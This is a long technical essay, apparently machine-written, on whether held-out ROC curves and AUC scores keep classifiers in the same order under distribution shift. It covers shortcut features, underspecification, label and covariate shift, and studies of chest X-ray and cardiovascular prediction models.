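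In *Models Out Of Line*, a 2022 study of image classifiers, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues call models with effective robustness "quite rare" and list the few methods known to produce them. One is pruning, which removes many of a network's connections. Another is training on images altered to resemble the expected target data. The rest start from a model pretrained on a larger and more varied data set, which the developer then uses with little or no further training, or blends with a fine-tuned version of itself. Miller and colleagues saw something similar when they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 photographs without training them on CIFAR-10. These models formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal.

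The rarity of effective robustness supports the second position, since candidates that all lack it will keep their order. But developers now routinely start from large pretrained models, so their candidates could easily include one that lies off the line. Developers also can't compute effective robustness before deployment, because fitting the line requires labelled target data for several models.

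Estimating effective robustness also requires a roughly linear relationship between performance before and after the shift. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 networks in three ways and fitted a separate line for each network design. The average R² was between 0.89 and 0.97 when the shift was a change in brightness, but between 0.10 and 0.47 when it was random noise, which is too poor a fit for the estimate to mean much.

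### Studies that measured the AUC

Mahbub and Biswas test the claim for AUCs most directly, using the 44 chest X-ray models whose AUC correlations were discussed earlier. They also report rank correlations, which measure how closely the order of the models after the shift matches their order before it. The source data are 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. Each model's AUC is averaged over the diagnoses that the collections share with the source labels.

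| External collection | Diagnoses | Rank correlation of held-out and shifted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 9 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 7 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC | 6 | 0.887 |
| RSNA | 1 (pneumonia) | 0.291 |

If the AUCs before and after the shift have a joint normal distribution on some scale, a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.89 means that the better of two randomly chosen models stays better about 85% of the time. A correlation of 0.29 means it stays better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 44 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92 for VinDr and from about 0 to 0.55 for RSNA. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when many are closely related.

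Mahbub and Biswas trained 31 of the models themselves, ranging from small convolutional networks to large vision transformers. Four more came from an existing library of X-ray models, and one was a network pretrained on radiology images. The other eight were pretrained image models, such as CLIP and a biomedical version of it, to which they added a simple classifier without retraining the rest. A high correlation is easier to get with models this different than with a shortlist of similar ones. One of the models they examined also gives constant predictions. Its AUC is 0.5 on any data, so including it raises the correlation slightly without testing whether AUC before a shift predicts AUC after it.

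The weak result on RSNA may be due more to the mismatch in diagnoses than to the shift. The correlation for the paper's own STAMP score rose from 0.311 to 0.663 when it was restricted to pneumonia, which supports this explanation. Developers should therefore compare held-out AUCs for the diagnosis the model will make.

All four correlations come from one preprint that used one source collection, and every shift is between sets of chest X-rays. But Mahbub and Biswas included the held-out AUC as a reference for judging their own score, so they had no obvious reason to make the AUC look good.

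There is less evidence from tabular data. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared up to nine pretrained models on three tasks and reported their AUCs before and after each shift. The tasks were predicting voter turnout in the American South from data on other regions, high lead levels in children's blood across levels of household poverty, and repayment of home-equity loans. The average gap between held-out and shifted AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. They conclude that models with a higher AUC before the shift tended to have a higher AUC after it, but they judge this from scatter plots and give no correlation.

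The loan task doesn't fit that conclusion well. The held-out AUCs all lay between 0.70 and 0.74, and two models from the middle of that range, TabICL and its successor, came out on top after the shift. But the held-out test set contained only 278 cases. An AUC near 0.72 on so few cases has a standard error of about 0.03 even when the classes are balanced, so the held-out order may have been partly noise to begin with. (Testing every model on the same cases cancels some of this error, but not all of it.)

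The three tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of 15 tasks that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt presented in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). They tested 19 types of model and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after the shift. This figure pools all the tasks, but only the correlation within a task matters for choosing a model. Some tasks are easier than others both before and after a shift, and this alone would produce a high pooled correlation even if the shift reordered the models within each task at random.

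Gardner and colleagues also found that held-out accuracy and the change in class frequencies together accounted for 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. The AUC doesn't depend on class frequencies, so this is another reason to be cautious about applying accuracy results to it. On the loan task, the accuracy of their baseline model fell by 22.6 percentage points, while no average AUC gap in the 2026 study exceeded 0.060. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but it suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from the change in the share of borrowers who repaid rather than from a worse ranking of borrowers.

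Many other medical studies report how much a model's AUC changes between hospitals, not whether models keep their ranking. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, the median change in AUC when a model moved to another hospital was −0.018, and in a quarter of cases the AUC rose by 0.032 or more. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, by Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, lists differences in patients, standard of care and predictor definitions among the causes of such changes. A hospital with harder cases can lower every model's AUC, so these changes don't imply that the ranking changed.

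*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.43 between an AUC on familiar data and an AUC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Because the second AUC measures detection, the correlation provides little evidence about whether classifiers keep their order on the classes they know.

### The shape of the curve

Mahbub and Biswas compared AUCs rather than ROC curves, as did Loza and colleagues. Two models' AUCs can stay in the same order after a shift even when their true positive rates at a particular false positive rate switch order. In this invented example, negatives have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both models, before and after the shift. Model D's positives have a mean of 2 before the shift and 1.2 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 both times. Model E's positives have a mean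 of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1 before the shift, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 after it.

| | AUC before | Positives caught before | AUC after | Positives caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.92 | 37% | 0.80 | 13% |
| Model E | 0.90 | 30% | 0.75 | 34% |

The shares of positives caught are measured at a false positive rate of 1%. Model D has the higher AUC both before and after the shift, so this pair would count in favour of the second position in any study of AUCs. But a fraud team that can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% would be better off with model E after the shift, when it catches more than twice as many frauds as model D. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to repeat the 44-model comparison using the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate instead of the AUC.

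## The case that held-out ROC curves miss what decides robustness

Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so any accidental regularity in the training data also appears in the held-out data, and a model that relies on it gets a better ROC curve. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on pasture and camels on desert sand. A classifier trained on them could learn to label any animal on green grass a cow. Testing it on held-out photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the cows in those usually stand on grass too.

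A larger test set reduces sampling error, which can also put two models in the wrong order, but it doesn't fix this problem. More held-out photographs of cows on grass would only confirm the classifier's excellent ROC curve.

### A shortcut in numbers

Suppose every case has two features, which are independent and normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1. The first is a lasting feature, whose mean is 1 higher among positives than among negatives in both the source and the target data. The second is a shortcut feature, whose mean is 2 higher among positives in the source data. Model A uses the lasting feature as its score. Model B uses the lasting feature plus twice the shortcut feature.

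Model A has an AUC of Φ(1/√2), or 0.760. Model B's mean scores for the two classes differ by 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the variance within each class is 1 + 2² = 5, so its AUC is Φ(5/√10), or 0.943. The table shows what happens when the shortcut changes.

| Shortcut in the target data | Gap between B's mean scores | AUC of B | AUC of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as before | 5 | 0.943 | 0.760 |
| Stops predicting | 1 | 0.624 | 0.760 |
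| Reverses | −3 | 0.171 | 0.760 |

When the shortcut stops predicting the label, B still gives it double weight, which adds noise that hides most of the lasting feature's signal. When the shortcut reverses, B scores a random positive below a random negative 83% of the time.

B has the highest held-out AUC of any weighted sum, because the best weights for features like these are proportional to the gaps between the class means, which are 1 and 2 on source data. More data and better training would only bring a developer closer to B. B's held-out ROC curve is also above A's everywhere. At a false positive rate of 10%, B catches 83% of positives and A catches 39%. Provost and Fawcett's convex hull method would therefore discard A, so the user would not have it when the shortcut failed.

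### Pneumonia and the hospital as a shortcut

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues looked for this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

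| Training data | Held-out AUC | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The AUC was significantly higher on held-out data than on outside data in three of the five comparisons. The other two comparisons tested the single-hospital networks on data from Indiana. Their AUCs were lower on that data, but not significantly. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real fall.

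The AUC of 0.931 is suspiciously high, since the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each set was tested alone. The combined score is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUC counts, the positive X-ray came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH, so a model could order them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

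A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves. On the pooled test set, the network trained on both hospitals beat the Mount Sinai network by 0.069. Its lead was only 0.003 within Mount Sinai and 0.016 within the NIH, so most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart.

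Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, partly because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%).

To test whether the shortcut caused the poor results elsewhere, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each set. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

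| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Held-out AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The order in Indiana is the reverse of the held-out order, a rank correlation of −1. The margins of error in Indiana are wide, about ±0.09, so comparing any two networks there gives only weak evidence. But if all five were equally good there, an exact reversal would have only a 1 in 120 chance of occurring. A fairer criticism is that each held-out AUC comes from a different mix of patients, whereas a developer would normally compare candidates on the same held-out data.

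The networks trained on the natural data did keep their order. The one trained on both hospitals was best on held-out data and best in Indiana, so a developer who picked it for its ROC curve would have chosen well, while expecting far too much from it. The order was less secure at a screening threshold. Zech and colleagues set thresholds that caught about 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set. On held-out data, the Mount Sinai network had a false positive rate of 57% and the NIH network 75%. In Indiana the rates were 91% and 82%, so the two networks changed places even though their AUCs did not. (With 39 positives, such a threshold depends on one or two X-rays, so this could well be noise.)

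Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray collections. They too could identify the source of an image almost perfectly. They report large drops in performance on outside collections, especially in the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Both measures depend on class frequencies, so label shift may explain part of the drop.

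Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labelled as showing the condition include the tube. A network that detects tubes could have a high AUC at every hospital that X-rays treated patients, and still miss the untreated patients who arrive in an emergency department. Testing at a second hospital might not reveal this unless its patients were also untreated.

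### Identical curves, different models

Model B had a higher held-out AUC than model A because it used the shortcut more. Two models can also have the same held-out curve while using a shortcut to very different degrees. Model F gives the lasting feature and the shortcut equal weight, and model G gives the shortcut seven times the weight. On source data, F's AUC is Φ(3/√4) and G's is Φ(15/√100). Both equal Φ(1.5), or 0.933, and the whole ROC curves coincide, so no amount of held-out data would help a developer choose between them. If the shortcut stops predicting, F's AUC falls to Φ(1/2), or 0.691, and G's to Φ(1/10), or 0.540.

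D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where the best held-out score requires a shortcut. For example, doctors had drawn ink around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of those lesions relied heavily on the ink. Because the ink carried some of the doctors' knowledge, a model had to use it to get the best score, so every well-trained model would share the defect. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, might return a sound model or a defective one depending on something as arbitrary as its random seed.

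In one experiment, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The standard test set had 3,712 images from four camera types used in training, and a second set had 287 images from a type that was absent from training. The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera type than the smaller sample would explain (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). This suggests that the extra variation is real but doesn't show that it is large. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but very different calibration on the new one.

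A similar experiment with ten networks for skin conditions was less conclusive. D'Amour and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy on patients with four skin types. On one type, accuracy varied between the networks more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but on the other three it did not. One such result in four tests is not very surprising, and D'Amour and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

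The effect was much clearer for everyday photographs. Fifty copies of one ImageNet network averaged 75.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on unaltered photographs had no clear relationship with accuracy on any of the altered ones.

Language models showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that share many words usually follow from each other, so word overlap works as a shortcut. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. The rank correlation between that score and accuracy on a test where the shortcut fails was only 0.07.

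These results are compatible with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found. Their models ranged from very poor to very good, whereas the fifty image networks differed so little on ordinary pictures that random error could explain the differences (p = 0.203). Ranking such similar networks by held-out accuracy is close to ranking them at random, so the order shouldn't be expected to hold on a new test. Underspecification therefore makes held-out results uninformative when candidates are nearly tied, but it is not in itself evidence that a clearly better model will fall behind under distribution shift.

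### Reversals across many models

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues make the stronger claim that models with better held-out results sometimes do worse after a shift. Wenzel and colleagues had not seen this in any of 172 pairs of data sets. Teney and colleagues reply that earlier studies chose their models in a way that hid it.

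They returned to Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten copies of a network trained from different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every copy, the classifiers retrained for longer tended to be slightly more accurate on the source hospitals but less accurate at the new one.

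The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so they also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed each group's members to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of held-out accuracy. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell, so the classifier that did best there was somewhere in the middle of the held-out range.

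When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten copies and kept only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes, the downward trend disappeared. The remaining models had similar held-out accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital, the same pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported. A study that trains every model for the same time, or discards those with lower held-out accuracy, can't find a trade-off between held-out accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift.

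This criticism is convincing when applied to research, but developers often build their shortlists the same way. A developer choosing among fully trained models would mostly find ties rather than reversals. The finding matters more when a developer uses held-out accuracy to decide how long to train, because the best stopping point for the source hospitals may be too late for the new one.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships, to different extents, on four of five other data sets. One of the clearest cases was Waterbirds, a data set made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water so that the background would act as a shortcut. This result shows that inverse relationships can occur, but it provides little evidence of how often they occur in data that wasn't designed to contain a shortcut.

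Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, investigated what else a reversal requires. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, mislabelled some of them, and trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher held-out accuracy tended to be more accurate after the shift when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate when many were.

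They repeated this with more than 400 models and satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut. The reversal appeared when the labels were noisy and the models had fitted all of them. With clean labels, or when training stopped before the models had fitted every wrong label, the two accuracies still rose together, so a shortcut alone was not enough to cause the reversal in these experiments. The satellite experiment used a noise probability of 0.5, far more than a careful developer would tolerate.

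Wrong labels can make a model depend on irrelevant features, because it can usually fit a mislabelled case only by using details that have nothing to do with the case's class. A model that fits many such cases depends on many irrelevant features, and small shifts in each can add up. Suppose a model gives a weight of 1 to each of k irrelevant features, and the shift changes each feature by a random amount with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. A positive case with a score of 5 loses k/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √k. Its score falls below zero 13% of the time with 5 irrelevant features and 87% of the time with 20. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this kind of error. Their simulation with noisy labels also shows that more training data can raise accuracy on the source data while lowering it after the shift, because a larger data set contains more wrong labels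 to fit.

The same mechanism reduces the AUC less than it reduces accuracy. If the negatives start with a score of −5 and undergo the same shift, their scores fall too. With 20 irrelevant features and balanced classes, accuracy drops from 100% to about 57%, but the AUC only drops from 1 to Φ(10/√40), or 0.943. As in the scanner example, most of the loss in accuracy comes from the threshold. Teney and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues measured accuracy, so some of their reversals might be weaker, or absent, in the AUC.

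### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

Models' accuracies before and after a shift often lie on a line, which is surprising if shortcuts are so damaging. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the benchmarks. A shift can expose a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut changes enough to do harm. They derive conditions under which this happens and show that the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks do show such a correlation, so they are poor tests of methods meant to remove shortcuts.

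In the example with models A and B, if the shortcut keeps its full strength in the target data, B stays ahead of A, and a researcher would conclude that removing the shortcut had made the model worse. That conclusion would be correct for that test set but might not hold for the next one. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends finding better tests by looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels.

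The argument is sound for researchers who want to compare methods of removing shortcuts. It is weaker as an objection to the second position, which concerns the shifts that usually occur in deployment. A benchmark with no harmful change in its shortcuts is useless for testing whether a method removes them, but it could still be typical of deployment. Showing that it isn't typical would require a sample of real deployments, which neither side has.

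In their other 2025 paper, on reversals within subsets of test data, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts but that averages hide them. Suppose one model is right on 70% of the cases in a subset that makes up 55% of the target data, and on 95% of the rest. A second model is right on 74% of the subset and 80% of the rest. The first model has the higher overall accuracy, 81% against 77%, but does worse on the subset, which contains more than half of the cases.

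Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to find such subsets. The method searches the target data for cases on which higher held-out accuracy predicts lower accuracy. Some of the subsets it found contained more than half of the standard test set. The researchers link the failures on wildlife photographs to shortcuts such as daylight, and the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives a medical example from the same work, in which chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

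A method that selects cases for a negative correlation will find some in almost any data set, but chance would not easily produce subsets this large whose cases have something in common. The subsets weren't simply the hardest cases either, since Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation near zero on the pictures that models most often got wrong. The result matters most to someone who will use a model on a particular kind of case. A clinic that mainly sees patients with pleural disease can't rely on an average over all patients, even if the average comes from the right hospital.

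### How strong a shortcut has to be

Defenders of ROC comparisons can reply that a reversal requires a strong shortcut to fail almost completely, which rarely happens in natural shifts. The example supports the first claim. If the shortcut's class means are d apart in the target data, model B's AUC is Φ((1 + 2d)/√10), which exceeds A's when d is above 0.62. The gap was 2 in the source data, so the shortcut can lose more than two-thirds of its strength before A overtakes B. Model F, which relies on the shortcut less, stays ahead of A until the gap falls to 0.41. A partly reliable shortcut still carries information, so a model that ignores it performs worse at every hospital where the shortcut works.

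The evidence for the second half is mixed. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained on natural data kept their order in Indiana, and the clearest reversals come from experiments in which researchers strengthened the shortcut or corrupted the labels. But the studies that found no reversals mostly compared fully trained models on whole test sets, where reversals are hardest to see. Teney and colleagues concede that the frequency of reversals is difficult to estimate. They expect them mainly under severe shifts, citing language tests as an example. On three benchmarks designed to defeat shortcuts in judging whether one sentence follows from another, an earlier study's results showed an inverse pattern, while its question-answering tests, with milder shifts, showed a positive one.

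So the reply is probably right about most shifts, and a developer who knows nothing else about the candidates should still prefer the one with the better held-out curve. But developers often know more. In deployment, the ink around the skin lesions would disappear rather than become slightly less reliable, because the model would see each lesion before a doctor had marked it. Anyone who knew how the photographs had been taken could have predicted this, but the ROC curve would not have shown it.

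## Which shifts leave the ROC curve unchanged

Knowing how a data set was produced can also help show whether an ROC curve will stay the same when class frequencies change. Provost and Fawcett's guarantee requires the distribution of scores within each class to stay the same, and in 2005 the journal *Machine Learning* published a dispute about when it is reasonable to expect this.

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against expecting the ROC curve to stay unchanged in two situations. In the first, classes contain subclasses, such as different kinds of fraud, whose frequencies change at different rates. In the second, the class depends causally on the inputs, so the class frequencies change because the inputs have changed. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*,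 replied that such cases exist but that the criticism was overstated. Fawcett was defending his own earlier work with Provost.

### When the inputs cause the class

Webb and Ting's example is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and he has no other commitments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition holds independently on half of all days, so he plays on a quarter of days. One model uses only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day. Another uses only his diary and predicts golf on every free day. Both models have a true positive rate of 1, and both have a false positive rate of 1/3, because a third of the days without golf are pleasant but busy and another third are free but unpleasant.

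| | Days with golf | False positive rate, weather model | False positive rate, diary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 25% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| In summer, when 80% of days are pleasant | 40% | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| After he retires, when 80% of days are free | 40% | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Golf becomes equally common in summer and after retirement, but a different model is better in each case. The golfer's rule for when to play never changes, so both are pure covariate shift. A model that used both inputs would make no mistakes in any row.

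Fawcett and Flach agree that an ROC curve is unlikely to stay the same in a domain like this, which they write as X → Y because the inputs X determine the class Y. They contrast it with Y → X domains, where the class produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. In one of their examples, an infection spreads but its symptoms stay the same unless the organism mutates. In the other, a factory coats fluorescent tubes with hot vapour, and a heating element that runs too cold leaves an uneven coating. This happens more often as the element ages, so defective tubes become more common but look the same as earlier ones. This is label shift, which leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

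They don't claim to know which type of domain is more common. They add that ROC curves are useful in both types when nothing in the world has changed and the developer just didn't know the class frequencies.

The infection and factory examples both depend on the new positives resembling the old ones. In an epidemic, clinics might start testing people with milder symptoms. In the factory, an ageing element might run colder every month and leave worse coatings. The class would still cause the inputs, but the mix of cases within the class would change.

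### When a class contains subclasses

Webb and Ting's other objection is that the mix of subgroups within a class can change, and it applies to Y → X domains too. Fawcett and Flach concede this for mobile-phone fraud. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and fraudsters have subgroups too. If one subgroup grows faster than the others, the true and false positive rates can change even though nobody behaves differently.

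Suppose two fraud detectors have the same false positive rate. Detector A catches 90% of frauds that use stolen cards and 50% of those that use fake accounts. Detector B catches 70% and 75%. If 80% of frauds use stolen cards, A catches 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 82% of all frauds and B catches 71%. If only 20% use stolen cards, A catches 58% and B catches 74%. The two detectors tie when about 56% of frauds use stolen cards.

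This can happen without a rise in the overall fraud rate, so a bank that monitored only that rate might not notice. The convex hull doesn't protect the bank either, because the bank may already have used it to rule out B.

The AUC can change in the same way. If a share w_j of positives belongs to subclass j and a share v_k of negatives belongs to subclass k, then

AUC = Σ_j Σ_k w_j v_k AUC_jk,

where AUC_jk is the chance that a random positive from subclass j scores above a random negative from subclass k. As long as the scores within each subclass keep their distribution, the AUC can't fall below the lowest AUC_jk. And if one model has a higher AUC_jk than another for every pair of subclasses, it has a higher AUC under any mix. A developer can therefore look for possible changes of order without guessing the future mix, by comparing the models pair by pair. The difficulty is that this covers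 only the subclasses the developer has thought of, and the estimates for rare ones will be noisy.

In medicine, this kind of difference between clinics is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test, which would seem better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy. They also imagine a test for bacterial infection whose sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study comparing patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with those from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity falls to 72% and its specificity to 92%. Since both rates are lower, the ROC curve must have changed.

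Prevalence and the two rates can also change together because many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For example, diabetes might be defined as a true fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more, which a blood test measures with some error. The test mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. In a population with higher glucose, a larger share of people with diabetes are well above the cut-off, so sensitivity rises, and a larger share of people without it are just below, so specificity falls. In a simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, both rates varied by about 30% as prevalence changed. Fawcett and Flach's infection example avoids this problem because it treats people as either infected or not.

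The sensitivity and specificity of real diagnostic tests often vary with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. This is good evidence that the two rates don't stay fixed at a given threshold, whereas under pure label shift they would. It is weaker evidence that the ROC curve itself changes, because a test whose sensitivity rises while its specificity falls may have moved along the same curve.

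### Predicting causes and predicting effects

Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, applies a distinction much like Fawcett and Flach's to medicine and also considers calibration. He defines a shift in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the mechanism that turns causes into effects stays the same. How the shift affects a model's performance depends on whether the model predicts a cause or an effect.

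Diagnostic models usually predict a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing. Heart attacks are more common among patients at an acute cardiac centre than among patients at a family doctor's practice, but they cause the same symptoms in both places. This is label shift, so a model moved from one setting to the other keeps the same AUC, but its calibration gets worse.

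Prognostic models usually predict an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A specialist hospital sees more high-risk patients, but patients with the same risk factors still have the same risk. Under this kind of shift, called covariate shift, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated if the source data included patients like the new ones, but its AUC will generally change.

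A third factor can also cause both the input and the outcome. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking becomes less common, calibration and the AUC may both change.

Van Amsterdam illustrated the theory with a simulation of three settings. For diagnosis, each patient has one measurement, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the patient is sick or 0 if healthy. Only the prevalence differs between settings. For prognosis, each patient has a risk drawn from a distribution that differs between settings, and the model's input is the log-odds of that risk. He trained a model in each setting and tested it in all three. The AUCs in the table are the values his settings imply for very large samples.

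| | Screening | General practice | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: prevalence | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Diagnosis: AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Prognosis: average risk | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Prognosis: AUC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The diagnostic models kept their AUC but lost their calibration, like the spam filter trained on equal amounts of spam and ordinary mail. The prognostic models stayed calibrated while their AUC changed. It is lower in the hospital than in general practice even though the average risk is the same, because the hospital patients' risks are closer together. (Van Amsterdam describes the hospital as the setting with the highest prevalence, but that is true only of his diagnostic settings.)

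The theory covers a single model, but a developer wants to know whether several models keep their order. The order stays the same if they all predict a cause from its effects, because every ROC curve stays the same, but it may change if they predict an effect from its causes. One of van Amsterdam's examples is predicting cardiovascular disease from age and diabetes, first in general practice and then at a diabetes clinic. To illustrate with invented numbers, leaving age aside, suppose the ten-year risk is 10%, plus 30 percentage points for diabetes and 30 for smoking. In general practice, 20% of patients have diabetes and 10% smoke, independently. A model that uses only diabetes then has an AUC of 0.656, and one that uses only smoking has 0.588.

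Diabetes is as dangerous at the clinic as it was before, but every patient there has it, so the diabetes model gives them all the same score and its AUC falls to 0.5. The smoking model's AUC also falls, to 0.555, but is now the higher of the two.

A model that used both factors and got every risk right couldn't be overtaken in this way. Ranking patients by their true risk gives the highest possible ROC curve for a given set of inputs, and pure covariate shift doesn't change those risks. This guarantee doesn't cover imperfect models, which include most real ones.

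### Evidence from medical models

Van Amsterdam tested the theory on data from Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of studies that tested published models on new patients. He used the 1,170 validations, of 342 models, that had an AUC from both the original study and the later one. For each he calculated the relative change in the part of the AUC above 0.5:

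δ = (AUC_later − AUC_original)/(AUC_original − 0.5).

For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 gives a δ of −0.2. If diagnostic models always predicted causes from effects, their δ would vary only through sampling error, while the δ of prognostic models would vary more. The variance of δ was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations tested diagnostic models, and those covered just 11 models. One or two large changes among the 16 could have reduced the ratio considerably. The confidence interval also assumes that the values of δ are independent and normally distributed, although many of the validations tested the same models. Prognostic models differ from diagnostic ones in other ways too. For example, they predict events months or years ahead, which leaves more time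 for treatment to change the outcome.

The review contained no numerical data on calibration, so van Amsterdam couldn't test the other half of the theory. Fehr and colleagues (2023) provide some support for that half in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*. They generated artificial populations that differed in age, the frequency of a gene variant and levels of the protein tau. Calibration stayed stable for models that used only direct causes of cognitive impairment and got worse for models that used its consequences. This held for all four types of model they tried, though they caution that it depends on the model being very well calibrated initially.

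Many real models use both causes and effects as inputs. A model for diagnosing heart attacks might use age, which is a cause, and chest pain, which is an effect. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers choose mostly effects if they need a stable AUC and mostly causes if they need stable calibration. But leaving out an input such as age may make a diagnostic model less accurate everywhere.

### A lower AUC from an equally good model

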